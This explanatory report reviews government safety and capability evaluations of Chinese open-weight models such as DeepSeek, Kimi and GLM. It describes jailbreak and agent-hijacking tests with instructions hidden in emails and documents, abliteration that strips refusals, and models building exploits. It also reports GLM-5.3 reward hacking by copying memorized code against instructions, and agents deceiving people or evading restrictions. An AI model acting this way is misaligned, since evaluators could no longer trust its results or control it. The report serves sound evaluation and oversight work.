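Ticong gave slightly different figures, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, but the gap is still large. Ticong said the requests concerned phishing, malware and other restricted uses. The ranges may cover different models or kinds of request.

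DeepSeek had recently rated the original R1's safety as moderate. The 94% figure is for R1-0528, so it doesn't directly contradict that rating. But R1-0528 did best of the three models on this test, so the original R1 did no better, which makes DeepSeek's rating generous.

The 94% response rate measures how often the model complied with requests, not whether its answers would have helped a criminal. Ticong described the outputs as detailed, but detailed instructions can be wrong or repeat what any search engine would find. CAISI's jailbreaking test measured only whether the model refused, whereas OpenAI had also measured how well gpt-oss performed dangerous tasks.

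Some of the gap between 94% and 8% could reflect system-level safeguards rather than differences between the models themselves. The American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, are available only through their developers' services, which may screen inputs and outputs. R1-0528 ran without such safeguards.

The obvious control is gpt-oss, the only American model in the evaluation that CAISI could have run in the same way as DeepSeek's models. NIST's announcement has no separate figure for gpt-oss on any security test. Its findings refer to "frontier models" on hijacking and "reference models" on jailbreaking, without specifying which of the four American models each group includes. A model as small as gpt-oss may not have counted as a frontier model.

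If the 8% jailbreaking figure is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of requests, and to that many only if the other three responded to none. Even 32% is about a third of R1-0528's rate. In that case, open weights do not explain DeepSeek's result, and another developer had trained an open-weight model to refuse far more reliably. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the 8% does not measure its response rate.

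Resistance to jailbreaks gives only limited protection when people host a model themselves, though, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST cautioned that its tests measured robustness against jailbreaks by prompt, and that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards however robust they are. The 94% figure is most relevant to companies that offer the public a chatbot built on DeepSeek, and to casual misuse by people who can't retrain a model.

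### Chinese Communist Party narratives

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American reference models. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The questions were open-ended.

Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. This description of the score is probably not quite right. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST defined the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question, and referred readers to the DeepSeek evaluation for the method. If CAISI scored the DeepSeek models the same way, V3.1's Chinese answers aligned, on average,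 with about one in eight of the talking points CAISI was checking for, and the 12% is not the share of answers that contained propaganda.

NIST's headline figure of "four times" is a fair summary of V3.1's results in Chinese, where its 12% is four to six times the American rate, but it is too high for English, where V3.1's 5% is only about twice the American rate. The figure covers DeepSeek's models as a group, however, and the two R1 models may have raised it. On a larger set of questions that CAISI used for Kimi K2 Thinking, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese. CAISI warned that scores from the larger set are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, so the 26% can't be used to rank R1-0528 against V3.1.

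On these numbers, an American company using V3.1 in English would encounter 2 or 3 more talking points per 100 than with an American model. This difference is real but small, and much smaller than the security gaps. The problem is more serious for Chinese speakers, including those outside China who use the model to read about history or the news.

A separate study supports the general finding. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions taken from Chinese-language news. It put each question to both models in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, which gave 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored the answers against written criteria, and human annotators also took part. R1 showed substantially more bias than o3-mini-high, and the amount depended on the language.

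DeepSeek's slant appeared in both English and Chinese, but not equally strongly. Some accounts played down this difference. iHLS wrote that DeepSeek's behaviour was consistent in the two languages, and took this as a sign that the censorship was embedded in the model. iHLS was right that it was embedded. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant must have come from training rather than from a filter on a DeepSeek server.

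### Adoption

CAISI also measured how widely people were using DeepSeek's models, since a weakness matters more in a popular model. NIST reported that downloads on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost 11 times the earlier figure. Ticong wrote "more than 1,000%". DeepSeek released R1 in January, so the growth is measured from a time when few people outside the field had heard of the company. With such a low base, the percentage sounds more dramatic than the number of added downloads might.

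Ticong also reported figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to many models. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in the four weeks after its release, about 25% more than the evaluation's American open-weight baseline received in its first month, which implies roughly 78 million for the American model. The baseline was presumably gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation.

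NIST nevertheless listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged behind American models. Both statements can be true, because far more people may have used closed models such as GPT-5, which cannot be downloaded. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day for a single user.

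People also modify the models they download. Daily Security Review reported that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those of the main American providers' models combined. Each modified version starts from the original's weights and can carry over its weaknesses, and its name may not mention DeepSeek or China.

### Stated limits and untested dangers

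CAISI was more cautious about its results than the headlines suggest. MeriTalk quoted its disclaimers that the results were preliminary, that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". This is hard to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that the evaluation showed American AI to be dominant. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also said its findings applied only to the domains and configurations it had tested. It wanted later work to cover more domains, more ways of deploying the models, and safety over longer periods.

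The American side of the comparison was also narrow, since all four reference models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk pointed out that xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language, was not among them. Including Grok might have raised the American averages on some tests. The results show only that DeepSeek's models did worse than these four, not that they did worse than American models in general.

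NIST's six findings also leave out several dangers that a developer would look for in a highly capable open-weight model:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The science benchmarks tested knowledge, and NIST reported nothing on whether a DeepSeek model could help someone make a pathogen or a poison.
- **Retraining by an attacker.** NIST gave no results for models whose refusals CAISI had trained away, or which it had trained further on dangerous tasks.
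- **Backdoors.** NIST reported no search for them, although the Commerce Department had asked CAISI for one. The hijacking tests dealt with instructions from an outside attacker, which is a different problem.
- **Misaligned behaviour.** NIST reported no tests for deception or cheating.

The privacy of DeepSeek's app was also outside these tests, since CAISI was running the weights itself.

The hacking tests came closer to a developer's test for dangerous capabilities. Cybench measures skills that a criminal could use, and V3.1 solved about 16 of its 40 tasks. NIST presented this as evidence that DeepSeek was behind. For someone worried about misuse, it matters more that a free model with almost no resistance to jailbreaks could solve these tasks. It also matters whether this would help a criminal do anything new, and judging that would take a threshold based on the harm a model makes possible,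 like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, rather than on the best competitor's score.

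## What did later government evaluations cover?

In the year after its DeepSeek report, CAISI published at least five more evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, all narrower. In December 2025 it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In 2026 it published reports on DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July (jointly with UK AISI) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October.

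| Evaluation | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards | Censorship | Adoption | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (CAISI, September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, December 2025) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | Yes | – | Yes | Cyber, biology | – | – | – |
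| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Cyber | – | – | Cyber | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (CAISI, September 2026) | Cyber | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Japan, October 2026) | Cyber | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that neither the report nor press accounts of it give a result. In 2025 NIST announced results for DeepSeek in six of the seven fields, and no later report gives results in more than three.

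CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from their published weights on cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's API and warned that testing through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI referred readers to the method in the DeepSeek report, so it presumably ran that model from its weights too.

A tester who hosts a model can also lower its performance by mistake. To check for this, CAISI reproduced some of the scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published for their own models. It used the developers' recommended settings and, for mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

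### General capability

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
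| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and beat Opus 4 in science, but both American models were clearly better at hacking and software work. The table also includes separate scores for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which were missing from NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results. gpt-oss beat V3.1 on both hacking tests, so a criminal who wanted a free model for hacking in late 2025 might have done as well with an American one.

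By 2026 the Chinese models had nearly caught up on several public benchmarks. They were much further behind on PortBench, a held-out benchmark that CAISI had built itself. PortBench gives a model a working command-line program and asks for the same program in another language, then runs hidden tests on the result. This table combines scores from CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, again in per cent:

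| Benchmark | Public? | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI replied that it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

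One possible explanation is that Chinese developers had trained their models on the public questions or similar ones. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both software tests. PortBench may instead be harder, and so better at separating strong models from middling ones. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like the older GPT-5. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro was weak. It also left out the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

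GLM-5.2 came out six weeks after the V4 Pro report. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

### Cost

In 2025 CAISI found that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. But when it later evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

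The price lists help explain this range. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. It charged less than OpenAI for cached input, which is text the model has already processed ($0.0145 against $0.075), and for output ($3.48 against $4.50). V4 Pro's price advantage should therefore be largest on long agent jobs, in which a model goes back over the same text at every step, and should disappear when a user keeps giving it new documents.

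CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. Buyers also pay for failed attempts, so these figures understate the cost of using a model that fails more often.

### Censorship and adoption

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

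This is a much wider difference between languages than CAISI had reported for V3.1. Moonshot may have trained the model to be careful mainly in Chinese, or the model may have learned to repeat the party's views from Chinese-language text. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also measure agreement with those views, although CAISI labels them as censorship, so a model that refused to discuss a banned subject at all could get a low score.

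A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point after release, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the model that had alarmed officials in Washington. Gpt-oss also comes in a version small enough to run on a good laptop, so more people can try it. Kimi's low download count makes its political slant less important for the general public, though CAISI saw the model's release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry.

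None of the reports that followed has results on censorship or adoption.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI tested agent hijacking again when it evaluated GLM-5.2, and this time it explained how it had chosen the attacks. It hid malicious instructions in the made-up emails, calendar events and documents each model worked with. It used four malicious tasks and started with 31 attack texts from public sources. For each model, task and hiding place, it used one group of scenarios to find the most effective text and another to measure how often that text worked. A real attacker would also look for the most effective attack before using it.

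None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that this alone is fairly weak evidence, so CAISI also used software that writes new attacks, tries them on a particular model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models, which had the advantage of their providers' system-level safeguards.

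CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models, which suggests that not all Chinese models share the weakness reported for DeepSeek in 2025. However, the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, a small basis for a general ranking.

### Refusals

CAISI also wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, to test whether GLM-5.2 would comply. It gave the model the requests first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both cases.

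In its 2025 announcement, NIST reported only whether DeepSeek's models responded. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, by checking them for keywords specific to each question. The best jailbreak tended to make answers less detailed and therefore less useful, which counting refusals alone would not have revealed.

The result was very different when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten hacking tasks without a malicious explanation. Each involved building a working attack from a software flaw, and the model never refused, through as many as 300 turns. Security researchers do the same work for legitimate reasons, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. But GLM-5.2's training seems to have taught it to react to openly criminal wording, which criminals can leave out.

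GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test, like the 2025 jailbreaking test, doesn't show how much real help the model could give.

The American models again ran with their providers' filters, and GLM-5.2 ran without any, so part of the gap may come from the filters.

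CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. It described its results as a lower bound on misuse, since people can remove refusals by "abliteration", a method that finds and suppresses the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, its researchers made an abliterated version themselves and found that they could weaken the refusals while the model still performed most of its normal tasks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

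### Kimi K3 and simulated attacks

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report between those dates, so they presumably used a hosted version. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of cyber tests. Publishing before the weights were due meant testing much less than CAISI had with GLM-5.2.

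One of the tests was ExploitBench, which Z.ai also uses. In each of its 41 tasks, the model gets a copy of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model earns up to 16 "flags" per task as it turns the flaw into a more powerful attack. The early flags are for steps such as reproducing a crash, and the last is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The overall score is the share of all available flags that the model earns, so it can do fairly well without ever completing an attack.

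Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2, but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

The agencies also tested K3 in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5.

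K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average of 17 is exact, the other nine reached only about step 15 on average, so the overall average understates what the model could do on a good run. An attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. Four closed models had already completed this attack, and the best two had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real network because it had no active defenders, had no penalty for setting off alarms, and was designed to include a route through it.

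### The ExploitBench scores

The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own assessment, finished two weeks earlier, has 21.4%. Neither document explains the difference. CAISI gave its score a margin of 0.9 points, so chance could produce such a gap but would not often do so. CAISI had also rewritten the benchmark to run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and the joint report doesn't say whether the agencies used that version again. These are the published scores for several models, in per cent:

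| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4 | – | – | 38.1 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 24 | 32 | – | – |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | 24.4 | – | 54.4 | – |
| CAISI, September 2026 | – | – | about 61 | – |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5 | – | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0 | – | 52.1 | – |

Japan's results show how easily the test set-up can change a score. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models on 2 October and concluded that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, and the model scored 3.8%, far below the older GLM-5.2.

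The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted work for scoring. The institute then changed three settings that controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and whether it had access to its earlier reasoning. The score rose to 52.1%, but the institute could not say how much each change had contributed.

The institute's first result was wrong by a factor of almost 14 and would have supported the reassuring conclusion of 2 October. The institute had reason to doubt it because other testers had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at this work. A government that is the first to test a new model has no earlier reports to compare with its own result. A developer that knows how its model should behave is less likely to make this mistake.

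CAISI's figure of about 61% is higher than the Japanese institute's 52.1% partly because CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. The Japanese result is close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported, so Z.ai seems to have described its model accurately, at least on this test.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The weights had been public for 20 days by the time of the report.

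The Japanese results show a large change in a short time. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the highest level of attack, on seven of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3 had achieved it on none in July, GLM-5.2 also achieved it on none, and Opus 4.8 did so on one. The comparison with Opus is less reliable because the institute appears to have reused an older score for that model, obtained before it revised the settings. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 would have cost about $680, or less than $17 each.

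The institute warned that these attacks worked on V8 by itself, whereas a complete browser has other defences, such as a sandbox that confines the code it runs. The flaws were also public, so the model might have learned about them or their solutions in training. But attackers can give an open-weight model any tools and instructions they like, so the institute cautioned against treating a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability.

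Anthropic had tested some of this a month earlier, giving each model ten attempts at every ExploitBench task. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Kumari. Claude Mythos Preview built one in 56. Fasano and colleagues described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, and Anthropic had restricted access to it because of that ability. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored nearly as high.

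Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, a skill ExploitBench does not test. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that a malicious web page could use to read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working attack. Kumari reported that this took eight hours, $20.40 in API charges and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Experts at Anthropic directed the work, so a beginner would probably get less out of the same model.

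A private security company, Irregular, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests weren't identical.

### Other governments' checks

UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without CAISI. Its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that such open models' safeguards were easy to bypass.

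Security services in South Korea and Taiwan examined Chinese AI apps in 2025, with different concerns. In February, South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data, including users' typing patterns, and used everything they entered for training. The service also found that the app called kimchi a Korean dish when answering in Korean but said it originated in China when answering in Chinese.

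In November, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported on five apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Ernie Bot, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. It objected to the data they collected and to answers that matched Beijing's position on Taiwan. It also found that the apps would write code for attacking computers under some circumstances.

The findings on data collection apply only to the apps. The downloaded weights might also produce politically slanted answers and attack code, but an app's operator can add its own filters and instructions. The two services would have had to test the weights to find out whether the model itself was the cause.

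### Misaligned behaviour

None of these government evaluations includes results on misaligned behaviour. CAISI had come closest with its earlier review of test transcripts, where it found GPT-5 looking up answers and found no such cases for R1. But CAISI was looking for cheating that could make its scores unreliable, a much narrower aim than finding out whether a model can be trusted.

In one set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model could compare the altered code with the memorized original. This broke no rule, but it made the model look better at finding flaws than it was. Cutting off internet access, a common precaution against cheating,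 would not have prevented it.

In other tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. It repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking. A less worrying explanation is that the model was bad at following an unusual instruction. The model's written reasoning might help to distinguish the two, for example if it showed the model planning a way around the rule. Irregular advised organisations that use such models to monitor the reasoning as well as the answers.

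Similar evidence also comes from outside government. In September 2026, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, The Straits Times reported. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, although some agents at American companies had.

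## How do evaluators decide that a model is months behind, and do they agree?

Several of these reports sum up a model's abilities by its capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of another model that performs as well. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months, and other testers' estimates for the best open-weight models range from three to ten months. To calculate a lag, evaluators combine many test scores into one measure of capability and then compare release dates, but they differ on how to do both.

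### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI combines benchmark scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, because solving eight hard tasks shows more ability than solving eight easy ones.

Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

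p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. A given rise in capability θ multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task.

CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks and finds the values of θ and δ that fit it best. For V4 Pro's chart, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. One benchmark has 30 mathematics problems and another has 489 software problems, but CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

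It then converted the capabilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro was therefore 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so its odds were about 14 times as high. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

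| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Scores on whole benchmarks differ by less than this. On ARC-AGI-2, the test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about four times as high. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro had a 98% chance on half the tasks and a 2% chance on the rest, for an average score of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would still fail most of the hard ones and score only 61%.

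V4 Pro also scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, the small American model that CAISI used to compare costs. But CAISI gave margins of error of 28 points for V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. The lead is smaller than that, so these results don't establish which model is more capable.

### From points to months

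CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scores higher than every earlier model from its country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. CAISI also names an American model of similar ability, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier.

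Evaluators often have to use judgement when they match a model to an earlier one. On an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 153.5. The lag is eight months if an evaluator picks the model with the closest score, GPT-5, but five months if the evaluator picks one that scored at least as high, Gemini 3 Pro. The gaps between these scores are much smaller than the uncertainty in them, which Epoch puts at 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 146 to 158 for GPT-5.

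The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more general objection to capability scales. It argues that no existing measure has points that always represent the same amount of improvement. Matching one model to another largely avoids this problem, because the scale only has to put models in the right order. The problem could affect CAISI's straight trend lines more, because stretching part of the scale would bend them.

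### How the choice of tests changes the lag

DeepSeek put V4 Pro two months behind American models and CAISI put it eight months behind, mainly because they chose different tests. V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but those did not include the three on which CAISI found it weakest.

Even within CAISI's suite, the ranking depends on the subject. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, by 97% to 92%, 96% to 95% and 96% to 94%. These tests have 30 to 58 problems each, so none of the leads is more than about two problems. V4 Pro trailed by 16 points on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language), 17 on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the full score.

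A single capability score can't show that a model is ahead in mathematics but behind in hacking. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to address this by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one. In CAISI's version, the weights determine how much each area counts. CAISI reported nine tests for V4 Pro, including one of abstract reasoning and one of hacking. If the weights apply to those nine, these two tests would each count for a fifth of the total, and PortBench, one of two software tests, would count for a tenth. V4 Pro trailed most on these three tests, which together would make up half the total, while each mathematics test would count for a fifteenth.

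Two months later, in its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped the abstract reasoning test and added ExploitBench to the hacking tests. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about 2 points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside hacking. GLM-5.2 came out almost eight weeks after V4 Pro, so if the two were equally capable, its lag should have been longer than V4 Pro's eight months. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, which explains some of the shorter lag, but dropping the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly, probably helped too.

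CAISI took several precautions against bias in V4 Pro's evaluation, though each has limits:

- **Choosing the tests beforehand.** A suite fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative, and another reasonable one might have given a different lag.
- **Using held-out tests.** DeepSeek could not have trained V4 Pro on PortBench's questions. ARC-AGI-2's were only "semi-private", meaning that some outside parties may have seen them. The precaution is also weaker for American models. In its July tests, CAISI had to send questions to closed models through outside services.
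- **Reproducing a published score.** The DeepSeek score that CAISI reproduced was for GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't require the model to use tools over many steps. The match therefore can't show whether CAISI's agent set-up suited V4 Pro.

In May, CAISI promised fuller accounts of PortBench and of its statistical method. Publishing PortBench's tasks would let outsiders check them, but developers could then train models on them.

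### UK AISI's study of the cyber gap

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. AISI gave the models the same tasks and looked for the earlier closed model whose results were closest to each open-weight model's, without using a common scale.

The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and working out how a compiled program works. Eighteen were set at the level of someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight at the level of an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

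The institute also tested models on simulated networks. On one of them, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when new. UK AISI treated these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it had lost track of a long plan.

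UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months from these tests. Its earlier, unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. It thought the new figures might slightly understate the open models' abilities because it had made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

### Why the estimates differ

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that leading open-weight models were three months behind on average. CAISI later estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind. Four weeks after that, in May 2026, Epoch estimated that the average gap since January was four months.

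Epoch's index also uses item response theory, but it combines overall scores from around 40 benchmarks, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains. CAISI uses results on individual tasks from fewer benchmarks, most of which it has run itself. Using more benchmarks should make Epoch's index less dependent on any one test. CAISI's approach gives it more control over how each model was run and lets it give much more weight to held-out tests.

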